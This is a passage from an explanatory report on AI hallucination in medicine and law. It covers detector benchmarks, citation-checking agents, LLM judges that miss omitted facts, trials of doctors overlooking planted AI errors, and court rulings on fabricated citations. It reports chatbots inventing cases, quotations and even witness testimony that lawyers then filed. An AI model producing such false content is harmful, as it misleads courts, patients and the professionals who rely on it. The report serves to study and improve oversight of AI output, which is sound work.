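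*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using open models from the Llama and Qwen families. The datasets include question answering, retrieval-augmented generation and summarising, which are also common tasks in hospitals and law firms, but none of the datasets is medical or legal. The table gives the range of AUROC across the four models that went through the full test.

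| Detector | What it uses | Question answering | Retrieval-augmented generation | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model's own estimate of how sure it is | 0.62–0.68 | 0.60–0.68 | 0.51–0.56 |
| Semantic entropy | Five repeated answers | 0.59–0.66 | 0.51–0.61 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Perplexity | The probabilities of the words in one answer | 0.67–0.76 | 0.62–0.74 | 0.54–0.64 |
| SAPLMA | A classifier trained on hidden states | 0.74–0.81 | 0.70–0.78 | 0.57–0.67 |

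Semantic entropy did much worse here than in the original experiments, and perplexity beat it on question answering for all four models with a fraction of the computation. Li and colleagues' test differed from the original in using five answers instead of ten, newer models, and GPT-4o-mini to mark the answers. They also trained SAPLMA on 60% of each dataset, so its training and test questions were of the same kind. Farquhar and colleagues had tried a simpler hidden-state classifier, which scored 0.687 and got worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. A hospital should therefore not expect the scores in the bottom row unless it can train the classifier on marked answers from its own wards.

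The summaries column is the most relevant to AI scribes and the least encouraging. None of the 16 detectors scored above 0.70 there with any of the four models.

Detectors that use hidden states can also perform poorly. CCS, another such method, scored only 0.54 to 0.62 on question answering, lower than perplexity for every model.

In law, Santra, Datta and Ghosh (2026), in *Peeking Inside LLMs*, had three small open models predict rulings by the European Court of Human Rights and the outcomes of bail appeals at India's Supreme Court. The models were right only 54% to 61% of the time. Classifiers that used the models' hidden states detected the wrong predictions with an AUROC above 0.85 in most settings. In the best case, withholding the predictions that the classifier flagged as wrong raised Llama's accuracy on the Indian appeals from 54.8% to 84.5%. This left answers for only 43% of the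 cases, because the classifier blocked 34% of the right predictions along with 85% of the wrong ones.

These results may have little bearing on hallucination. Each question had only two possible answers, so recognising a wrong prediction also reveals the right one. In effect, the classifier had learned to predict rulings from thousands of decided cases. When Santra and colleagues reversed every prediction it marked as wrong, accuracy on the Indian appeals was 74.9%, with no case left unanswered. That doesn't show that a classifier could recognise an invented citation. The accuracy is also lower than its AUROC of 0.95 on cases held back from the training data would suggest. Appeals succeeded more often in the final test than in the training data, which may have lowered its accuracy.

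The main attraction of these classifiers is speed. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes one that reads three of a model's layers and updates a hallucination score after every token, so a system could stop an answer partway through. The classifier adds less than 0.5% to the computation needed to run the model, and Ant Group has released versions for 29 open models. A hospital that uses a closed model such as GPT-6 or Claude over the internet can't see the model's hidden states, so it would have to rely on the developer to run such a classifier.

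### Checking claims against a source

Claim checking doesn't need access to the model. The software splits a text into individual claims, searches the source for a passage relevant to each one, and classifies the passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or not settling it. Das and colleagues checked legal answers this way, and the Mount Sinai researchers did the same with summaries of patients' records.

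The result depends on how the software splits the text. "The patient has taken ramipril 5 mg daily since March for high blood pressure" could count as one claim or as five (the drug, dose, frequency, start date and reason). If only the dose is wrong, the sentence's error rate is 100% when counted as one claim and 20% when counted as five. In Belikova and Rykov (2026, *Mycelium*), one detector's output scores anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the answer key marks errors by character, word, name or sentence. Human annotators also disagree about where an error begins and ends. In 22% of the pairs of differing annotations they compared, the two people had marked the same errors but one had marked longer passages. Two vendors' accuracy figures are therefore comparable only if both come from the same test.

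Splitting longer texts into claims also makes semantic entropy usable on them. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and split them into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. If the new answers disagreed with one another or with the claim, the claim was probably a guess. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true.

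### Checking citations

A court brief doesn't come with copies of the cases it cites, so a checker has to find them first. To test how well AI can do this, Liu and colleagues assembled 1,300 short excerpts. They took 1,000 from appeal briefs lawyers filed before 2022, when AI-written text was unlikely, and planted errors of the five kinds described earlier in half of these excerpts. The other 300 were the model-written holdings they had checked by hand. They set aside 390 of the 1,300 excerpts for the final test.

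The researchers ran several models as agents, meaning that the model chose its own next step. It could look up a citation in CourtListener, a free database of American cases, read the opinion or search the web, with a limit of 30 steps per excerpt. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors as an agent and 58.2% without these tools. Its F1 score, a single figure that combines precision and recall, was only 55.0%:

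**F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)**

GPT-5 had a recall of 84.4% and an F1 of 55.0%, which implies a precision of about 41%, so roughly six in ten of its flags were false alarms. Anthropic's agent Claude Code, running the Opus 4.8 model, had higher precision (76.1%) but lower recall (62.8%), and its F1 of 68.8% was the best in the test.

| Share of planted errors found | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
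|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | 100% | 93.5% | 100% |
| Mismatched name | 100% | 83.8% | 100% |
| Misquotation | 95.2% | 71.7% | 78.6% |
| Misrepresented content | 83.2% | 66.4% | 60.3% |
| Wrong page | 52.8% | 3.6% | 18.9% |

The perfect scores in the top row may overstate the agents' ability. Liu and colleagues made up the non-existent citations by combining random numbers with series of law reports that don't exist, such as a fourth series of the *California Reporter*. Citations invented by chatbots often name a real series, which makes them harder to recognize as fake at a glance.

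Paywalls explain much of the weak performance at the bottom of the table. American judgments are public, but the official page numbers for many of them are available only through Westlaw and LexisNexis. About a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, so they could not confirm, for example, that a quotation was on page 514 rather than 511.

Cases missing from a database also cause false alarms. The test included 132 correct citations that CourtListener couldn't find, mostly because they used Westlaw's or LexisNexis's own reference numbers. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as errors, apparently treating a failed search as proof that the case didn't exist. GPT-5 flagged 25%, and confirmed 40 of the others from sources such as later filings that cited the same case. Claude Code flagged 11%. It often searched for the opinion by its content rather than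 its reference number, which avoids false alarms but leaves the number unchecked.

These gaps hurt self-represented litigants most. A free checker may flag a real case as fake, and they can't easily verify it when a commercial search can cost up to $100. Free databases such as CourtListener also don't show whether a later court has overruled a case. In Canada, the free database CanLII has nearly complete coverage of decisions since 2001, and a tribunal there has pointed out that checking whether a case exists takes only a simple search.

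Precision would probably be lower on ordinary briefs, because half of the excerpts from real briefs contained planted errors. The agents would also have more trouble with longer documents. The median excerpt had two citations, yet GPT-5 ran out of steps on 29.5% of them, often after repeating a failed search. The longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000 citations. Some apparent false alarms were mistakes by the original lawyers, such as *Fuentes v. Shervin* for *Fuentes v. Shevin*. The researchers found more than ten of these mistakes and corrected the answer key.

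### LLM judges and missing facts

An LLM judge is the simplest detector to set up. For an AI scribe, the judge reads the transcript and the note and reports any problems. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a companion to the same group's audit of three scribes, tested whether such judges detect omissions.

The test needed notes with a known fact missing. Public collections pair consultations with clinicians' notes, but all 98 notes that the researchers checked with AI models differed from their transcripts in some important way. The researchers therefore used AI models to list the facts in each transcript and correct the note until it matched the list. They then made copies with one error each, which gave them 500 pairs of a clean and a flawed note. The flawed note lacked a fact in 298 pairs and had an added or altered fact in the other 202.

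Fox and colleagues built eight versions of a judge, varying whether the instructions mentioned completeness as well as accuracy, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score out of ten, and whether it ran once or eight times. They measured how often the judge rated a flawed note below the clean version of the same note, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is chance. The eight versions scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

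A hospital has no error-free copy of each note to compare it with, so the judge has to assess the note alone. The version of the judge that flagged the most omissions caught 42% of the notes with omissions but also flagged 32% of the clean ones. Wrong statements are easier to find than omissions, but still hard to find. On a separate collection of medical texts in which physicians had labelled the errors, the best of the eight versions caught 51% of the flawed texts and flagged 10% of the correct ones.

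The judge probably misses omissions because they leave no text for it to check. Changing the instructions helped only a little. Composo, the researchers' employer, uses a judge whose prompt includes the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line did not help. Adding an explicit request to report omissions raised detection from 13% to 26%, and the judge flagged 12% of clean notes in both cases. The researchers also used software to rewrite the prompts, but this brought no real gain on new consultations.

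These results come from one family of GPT models. When Fox and colleagues ran two of the eight versions on a Gemini model, the gap between omissions and other errors remained, but one version caught about 20% of the notes with omissions while flagging at most 4% of clean notes. The choice of model therefore affects how useful a simple judge is.

### Listing the facts first

Detection improved when the researchers checked for each important fact separately instead of asking whether anything was missing. Their fact-by-fact system first lists the important facts using only the transcript. A second model removes doubtful items and grades the rest by severity. The judge then checks whether each fact is in the note, and the system flags the note if any critical fact is absent. This caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and flagged 2.7% of the notes without one. It caught 39.7% of omissions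 of critical facts, such as a drug allergy.

Giving an ordinary judge the same kind of list but still asking for one overall score closed only about a third of the gap between an ordinary judge and fact-by-fact checking. Averaging the separate verdicts also lost most of the information, because one missing fact in about 38 hardly changes an average. Clean notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%.

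A cheaper method uses one prompt to have the model list the facts and check them all in a single call. It works only if the model can reason before answering. The method caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission and flagged 6.2% of the clean ones, at about 5 cents a note instead of 45. Unlike the fact-by-fact system, which identifies the missing fact, it outputs only a score, so a doctor who sees a warning has to compare the whole note with the transcript.

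If a hospital checked 1,000 notes and omissions were as common as in the audit of commercial scribes, 154 notes would have one. At 24.6% detection and 2.7% false alarms, the fact-by-fact system would catch about 38 of the 154, miss 116 (three-quarters) and wrongly flag 23 of the other 846. About 62% of its warnings would be right, so doctors would have reason to take them seriously. But a hospital that treated the absence of a flag as approval could end up less safe than before.

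Fact-by-fact checking also misses some kinds of error. Its coverage score did worse than all eight simple judges at recognising added or altered content, because inventing a fact doesn't remove any of the real ones. A hospital would need a second detector for inventions. The single-prompt method didn't have this problem. When a note omitted the main statement of a fact but repeated the fact elsewhere, such as a finding missing from the examination section but mentioned in the diagnosis, the fact-by-fact system caught none of 57 cases and the single prompt caught four.

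### From the benchmark to real notes

Fox and colleagues warn that none of their benchmark thresholds carried over to notes from real products. They ran the detectors on 261 notes from their earlier audit, 87 with a confirmed omission and 174 with no confirmed error. The fact-by-fact system caught 51.7% of the omissions but flagged 22.4% of the notes with no confirmed error. The single prompt caught 85.1% and flagged 44.2%. Resetting its threshold on the real notes reduced false alarms to 5.2% but also reduced detection to 32.2%.

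The table applies the benchmark and real-note rates to the same 1,000 notes.

| Detector | Source of the rates | Omissions caught (of 154) | Other notes flagged (of 846) | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple judge, eight yes-or-no votes | Benchmark | 65 | 272 | 19% |
| Fact by fact | Benchmark | 38 | 23 | 62% |
| Single prompt | Benchmark | 57 | 52 | 52% |
| Fact by fact | Real notes | 80 | 190 | 30% |
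| Single prompt | Real notes | 131 | 374 | 26% |
| Single prompt, new threshold | Real notes | 50 | 44 | 53% |

Picking notes at random would be right 15% of the time, so the simple judge's warnings are worth very little.

The rates rose on real notes because each benchmark note had one planted gap in an otherwise complete text, while real notes omit facts in many places. The fact-by-fact system found an average of 2.0 missing facts per real note, compared with 1.1 on the benchmark. Some of the false alarms may be real omissions, since the earlier audit rejected any error that a reviewer could defend, so the precision figures for real notes are probably too low. A hospital would still have to pay clinicians to find the omissions in a sample of its own notes, then use that sample to set the threshold.

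The content of the warnings was more reliable than the thresholds. The fact-by-fact system flagged 45 of the 87 real notes with a confirmed omission, and in 34 of those 45 (76%) its warning identified the same missing fact as the audit. Fox and colleagues matched the facts by their wording, so the 76% is approximate.

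## Studies of people checking AI output

Automatic detectors miss so many errors that hospitals and law firms mostly rely on the professional who reads and signs each AI draft to catch them. Researchers test this safeguard by giving people drafts or advice with known errors and counting how many they find.

### Planted errors in messages to patients

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues tested doctors who answer patients' online messages. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore-Washington area reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies, four of which contained a significant error. One draft misspelled a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood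 clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* gives an average miss rate of two-thirds for 20 doctors checking four faulty AI drafts. At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and 35% to 45% sent each faulty draft without changing a word. For each draft, at least a fifth of the doctors therefore made edits but left the error in, so an edit doesn't prove that somebody checked the facts. Only five doctors noticed the error in the child's reply, and only one corrected all four drafts. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

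This was a small simulation, and doctors may take more care when a real patient will read the reply. But 22% of the drafts contained a significant error, about four times the share of AI-written notes that doctors at Davis rated as a serious risk. Biro and colleagues suggest that even at that error rate, the sound drafts may have made the doctors less vigilant. The results also don't show how many doctors would have made the same mistakes if they had written the replies themselves.

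The doctors did have one advantage over LLM judges. Fox and colleagues report that the doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, whereas the judges were much worse at catching omissions. However, *For the record*, a review of AI transcription in dentistry and other health care, concludes from simulation studies that omissions may be particularly hard for reviewers to catch. The findings could differ because the tasks do: a doctor answering a message can see the patient's symptoms on the screen, but a doctor checking a scribe's note usually has to remember what the patient said.

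### Wrong advice in randomised trials

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, even when other evidence contradicts it. Qazi and colleagues tested for it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the doctors got the original recommendations, and the other half got versions with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

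The doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered reasoning scores in those cases by about 28 points on average. Reading a wrong recommendation probably had a still larger effect, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

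These results show that wrong advice is worse than right advice, but not that it is worse than no advice, because every doctor in the trial had access to an AI. Some doctors given flawed advice might have got the same cases wrong without it. To estimate how many errors the advice caused, researchers need a group without AI or a record of what each doctor thought before seeing the advice.

### Explanations

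In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases each. They randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, and left the model's mistakes in the advice.

| Advice | AI's first diagnosis was right | Gain in accuracy over no AI (95% confidence interval) | Radiologists gave the AI's wrong diagnosis |
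|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25.0–30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 65% | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63.3–80.0% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was wrong as well as the diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors spot the AI's errors, but their figures support this only when compared with the list of five. Radiologists who saw the reasoning repeated wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost no explanation. They also accepted a correct diagnosis slightly more often when its explanation was wrong (94.0%) than when it was right (90.8%), which doesn't suggest they were checking the reasoning closely.

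Part of the benefit came from better advice, since the model was more accurate when it reasoned step by step. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning persisted when the researchers adjusted for this difference in accuracy, but not when they looked only at cases where all three kinds of advice were right or all three were wrong. The comparison of wrong diagnoses is also rough, because each format had only four to seven cases, and these were not always the same ones.

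### Citations and warnings

Citations let a reviewer check an AI's answer against its sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries answer 16 questions each. The doctors first answered alone. They then saw an AI's answer with passages from its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answer.

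The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% across the 736 decisions. They corrected 110 of their 215 wrong answers and changed 23 of their 521 right answers to wrong ones.

Doctors were much more likely to give up a right answer when they thought a cited source supported the AI's wrong one. In 48 decisions, the doctor started with the right answer and the AI had the wrong one. Doctors kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought no source supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. Trusting a supported answer was still sensible overall, because the AI was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the doctors saw support and on 65.8% of the others.

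Chanda and colleagues didn't assign citations at random, so they can't show that the citations caused the doctors to change their minds. A doctor who already found the AI's answer convincing may have read the source more generously, despite instructions to judge the two separately. The doctors also committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, which may have protected them from its errors more than ordinary use would. They were answering exam-style questions, so the results don't show whether highlighting the relevant part of a transcript would help a doctor find an invented symptom in a note.

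Warnings may also help. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) followed up their first trial with *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. All 72 doctors could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numeric rating and a traffic light for each case, based on averaged ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial doesn't replicate the first one, since both groups received wrong advice, and it can't show which part of the warning helped. The researchers also inserted the errors themselves, and other models may be less likely to flag a natural error because they may make the same mistake.

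### Ignoring good advice

Reviewers can also reject or overlook correct advice. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had 101 American generalist doctors write treatment plans for cases they would normally refer to a specialist. Each doctor did some cases without AI, some with a chatbot and some with any resource they liked, in varying order. Doctors wrote better plans when they had access to AI, but they often left out the chatbot's good recommendations. If they had included all of its recommendations, their plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and the chatbot's own answers. Those who used the chatbot exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages per case.

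Editing doesn't necessarily improve an AI draft. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes a simulation in which supervising doctors reviewed notes and messages to patients written by the AI system g-AMIE. The doctors accepted the message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of cases. They often edited the notes, mainly to shorten them, but independent evaluators found no statistically significant improvement in the diagnoses or treatment plans. The original notes may have needed little clinical correction, so the lack of improvement doesn't prove that the doctors missed anything.

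The combined evidence on doctors working with language models is still limited. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten studies and found a gain of 4.9 percentage points on combined scores for diagnosis and treatment, but this figure was based on only two of the studies. Documentation quality improved, but factual error rates remained at about 26% to 36%.

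### What doctors change before they sign

Usage logs show how much doctors edit AI drafts in real clinics. In the Davis pilot, the scribe's vendor gave Taylor and colleagues editing data for 960 notes. Doctors left 14.9% of these notes unchanged, and they changed 9.0% of the words in the median note. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

Doctors may have read the notes they left unchanged. In a separate sample from the pilot, doctors had no quality concerns about 68% of the drafts, so many notes may not have needed edits. And a heavily edited note may still contain a wrong dose, as the message experiment suggests. The percentage of words changed is therefore a poor measure of checking, but Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking it because a sudden rise in unedited notes could mean that a hospital's doctors are becoming less careful.

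Doctors do correct serious errors in AI-drafted notes. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, most of them frequent users of an AI scribe. One draft had attributed a spouse's transplant history to the patient. Another had included a discussion of a different patient's chemotherapy, which the scribe picked up when a nurse came into the room. Clinicians also restored uncertainty that the scribe had removed, for example when it changed "possibly" to a definite diagnosis.

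But only 17 of the 30 gave protecting the accuracy of the record as a reason, while 25 mentioned billing, legal or evidentiary requirements and 26 wanted a more professional or readable note. Clinicians' actual edits may be more factual than these answers suggest. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, an analysis of notes from 200 consultations, the most common changes were to orders such as lab tests (40.0%), followed by symptoms (30.3%) and prescriptions (27.3%). Changes to language style were rarer (7.2%). Neither study counted the errors that clinicians left in.

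### Why lawyers did not check

The evidence on lawyers comes mainly from those caught filing false citations. Liu and colleagues cite three federal cases in which lawyers gave lack of time as a reason for not carefully checking AI-generated citations: *Kaur v. Desso* in New York, *Dehghani v. Castro* in New Mexico and *Lexos Media IP v. Overstock.com* in Kansas. Lawyers trying to avoid a penalty have a motive to choose a sympathetic explanation. The cases also don't show how many other lawyers check every citation and remove the false ones before filing.

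Self-represented litigants often have a different reason: they don't know AI can invent a case. Courts agree that opposing lawyers, clerks and judges are badly placed to check citations for the filer.

The doctors in the medical experiments read the drafts and overlooked the errors, whereas a lawyer who files an invented case has often not looked it up at all. A rule that requires lawyers to open every case they cite could prevent many of these filings. Telling doctors to read more carefully would probably do less to reduce the number of errors they miss.

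### Can the signer be the safeguard?

Wu and colleagues point out that developers expect doctors to review every output and take responsibility for it. There are good arguments for this, since the doctor who saw the patient has information that the software lacks, and a lawyer can open the cited case. *For the record* cites evidence that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%.

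The opposing argument is that people are bad at watching for rare mistakes. AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant if an AI seldom errs, and that time pressure makes them more likely to over-rely on it. It adds that people remember information better when they produce it themselves, so doctors who use scribes may recall less about their patients. That would make it harder for them to check the scribe's note.

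Careful checking also uses up the time that AI is supposed to save. *For the record* reports that editing a draft note took an average of 4.5 minutes in simulations, which would add up to an hour and a half a day for a doctor with 20 patients. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that the drafts saved only about 20 seconds per reply.

Making the signer responsible for errors does not show how often errors are caught, and the available estimates vary widely. Suppose 53 of every 1,000 AI-written notes contain a serious error, as in the Davis pilot. If doctors missed two-thirds of these errors, as in the message experiment, about 35 would enter the record. If they did as well as the reviewers of speech recognition notes, about six or seven would. Neither miss rate comes from AI scribes in normal use, so a hospital should measure its own rather than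 assume that a signed note is correct.

One argument against relying on the person who signs off AI output to catch its errors is that fluent text may increase automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. Its clearest evidence of automation bias comes from a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% in the most experienced group and from 79.7% to 19.8% in the least experienced.

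The other argument is that vigilance fades when errors are rare, but errors were common in these experiments. The advice or draft was faulty in 22% of cases in the message experiment, 30% of the later mammograms and 50% of cases for the doctors in Pakistan who received flawed advice. At an error rate of 1%, a doctor would have to review about 400 drafts to see four errors, instead of the 18 in the message experiment. That would take weeks of ordinary work, and these experiments were too short to show how carefully doctors would still be reading by then.

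## Court records of fabricated citations

Fabricated citations have left an unusually public record, because when opposing lawyers or judges look up the cases in a brief and find an invented one, the judge often says so in a published ruling.

Checking a citation can be quick. In *Ndaryiyumvire v Birmingham City University* (2025), an English judge looked up the reference numbers of two nonexistent cases cited in support of amending a claim. One number belonged to an immigration case and the other to a compulsory purchase dispute.

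The first widely known example was *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in New York. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's online database of such rulings, describes how two lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned these cases, the two lawyers who had cited them stood by them and filed supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He found that they had acted in bad faith, mainly because of what they did after the cases were questioned.

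### Charlotin's database

Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started the database in April 2025 because he could find little data on legal hallucinations, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). He includes a decision if the court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material. He leaves out mere allegations, with some exceptions that he calls judgment calls, and doesn't try to track every fake citation. Many of the decisions contain only a warning, not a penalty.

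The list had about 120 decisions in May 2025. The later totals below come from the database itself, Robert's article, NPR (2025), Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) and Vaquill (2026), a legal data company that analysed a download of the database.

| Date | Decisions listed | Average added per day since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July 2025 | 206 | – |
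| 29 December 2025 | 712 | 2.9 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.3 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | 3.4 |

Robert also reports that the number of cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools, but part of the fall may disappear as he finds more rulings. The 2026 cases total 1,390, which leaves 944 from earlier years. The database held only about 712 cases at the end of December 2025, so he must have added about 230 older ones since then. The third quarter would match the first if he found another 86 cases from the third and none from the first.

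### Who files them, and what is wrong with them

In October 2026, 1,492 of the 2,184 decisions (68%) were American, partly because court information is easier for Charlotin to get in the United States. In the UK, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate tracker. His *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) counts both suspected and confirmed cases. Lee thinks there may be many more, because lower courts leave many rulings unpublished, according to Закон і Бізнес's *Прецедент, якого не існує* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on a Guardian report.

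Of the American entries, Vaquill attributes 885 (59%) to self-represented litigants and 587 (39%) to lawyers. Most of the remaining 20 or so involve experts, judges and prosecutors. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a blog post quoting the Guardian, says most British cases this year also came from people without a lawyer, often in employment tribunals. These figures don't show who makes more errors per filing, because nobody knows how many people in each group use AI.

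Invented cases are the most common type of error. Charlotin lists 50 decisions dated 9 to 23 January 2026, and 47 involved at least one invented case. Seventeen involved a misrepresented source and ten a false quotation, with some decisions in more than one category. Invented cases may be the most common partly because they are the easiest to prove. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which observed in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of the law. If AI tools are producing fewer invented cases and more of these other errors, Charlotin's count could fall faster than the number of misleading filings.

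### Why the count is not an error rate

To calculate an error rate, researchers would need to know how many filings people wrote with AI. Suppose litigants and lawyers submit 100,000 such filings in a year and courts find hallucinations in 500 of them, or 0.5%. If AI use triples and the share drops to 0.3%, the number of filings with hallucinations rises to 900 even though the average filing is more reliable. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

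The count is also incomplete. Opponents and judges miss some invented cases, and a party may withdraw a citation before any judge writes about it. Rulings that do exist are hard to find. A law librarian at UNC Law Library tracked them with an automatic search for the warning that Westlaw attaches to invented citations, but the alerts stopped when Westlaw changed the wording. Each decision counts once, no matter how many fake citations the filing contained. Many of the January entries involve a single invented case, while NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York foreclosure appeal with 23 fake citations.

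It can also be unclear whether AI was responsible. In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two invented cases in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer admitted that they didn't exist and that she had not checked them properly, but denied that anyone had used generative AI to write that section. The court removed the citations and the arguments based on them, and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel without determining where the citations came from. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) reports that Axis Intelligence nevertheless included the case in its tracker of 48 AI incidents, a list separate from Charlotin's. Axis's rules exclude rulings that don't establish the origin of a false citation, so this ruling doesn't support the entry, although the lawyer's denial doesn't prove that AI played no part.

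Charlotin's database contains similar uncertainty. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, 321 list the AI tool as "Implied" and 145 as "Unidentified". In one Kansas case, the court did not establish whether the brief contained hallucinations, and Charlotin relied on PelAIkan, a citation checker he developed, which found at least two. In *Gharavi v. Google*, a judge accepted that a nonexistent case had come from Bloomberg Law, a commercial database, and declined to penalise the lawyer. AI is still the most likely source of most of these errors, because a typing mistake can produce a wrong page number but is unlikely to produce a whole invented case.

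### Invented witnesses in New Mexico

In 2025, the lawyer Stephen Aarons took on the appeal of a man sentenced to life in prison for murder. Scarcella (2026) reports in *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal* that Aarons gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, expecting a "bulletproof summary". He filed the resulting brief without checking it.

The brief included testimony from four witnesses who did not exist, two of them police officers. It also misrepresented two of the New Mexico Supreme Court's own decisions and attributed false testimony to real people, including a claim that the defendant had threatened one of them. A citation checker could have caught only the errors about the decisions. Someone had to compare the brief with the trial record to find the invented testimony.

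In August 2026, the court ordered Aarons to explain the false material and then questioned him at a hearing. He said he had not understood how far AI could invent facts, which the justices found hard to believe after three years of news stories about it. On 9 September they held him in contempt.

Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) reports that Aarons had to pay $5,000, could not appear before the court until any disciplinary proceedings ended, and was replaced on the case by a public defender. The justices struck every brief filed in the appeal and planned to order new ones, so Aarons's client kept the right to appeal but has to wait longer for a decision. Aarons had not told him about the errors in the brief or the contempt proceedings.

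### A nonexistent case in an English prosecution

In October 2025, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), the main public prosecutor in England and Wales, decided to charge a boy with an offence he allegedly committed when he was 11. His solicitors asked for a review. On 21 April 2026, a senior prosecutor decided to continue the prosecution, and her written decision cited *R v J* [2024] EWCA Crim 3529 three times. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) reports that no such case exists. A chief prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later, so the second review did not stop the error.

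The boy's lawyers could not check the citation until 7 October, when the CPS sent them the record. They found the problem before the High Court hearing on 20 October. The prosecutor said she had meant to cite a real decision from 15 years earlier. The two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled that the error made no difference to the outcome. The Guardian understands that the citation came from an AI answer in an internet search.

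This false citation went undetected for more than five months because it was in an internal document. If the boy's lawyers had not challenged the prosecution, it might never have been found. Public officials write many such documents, and opposing lawyers read few of them.

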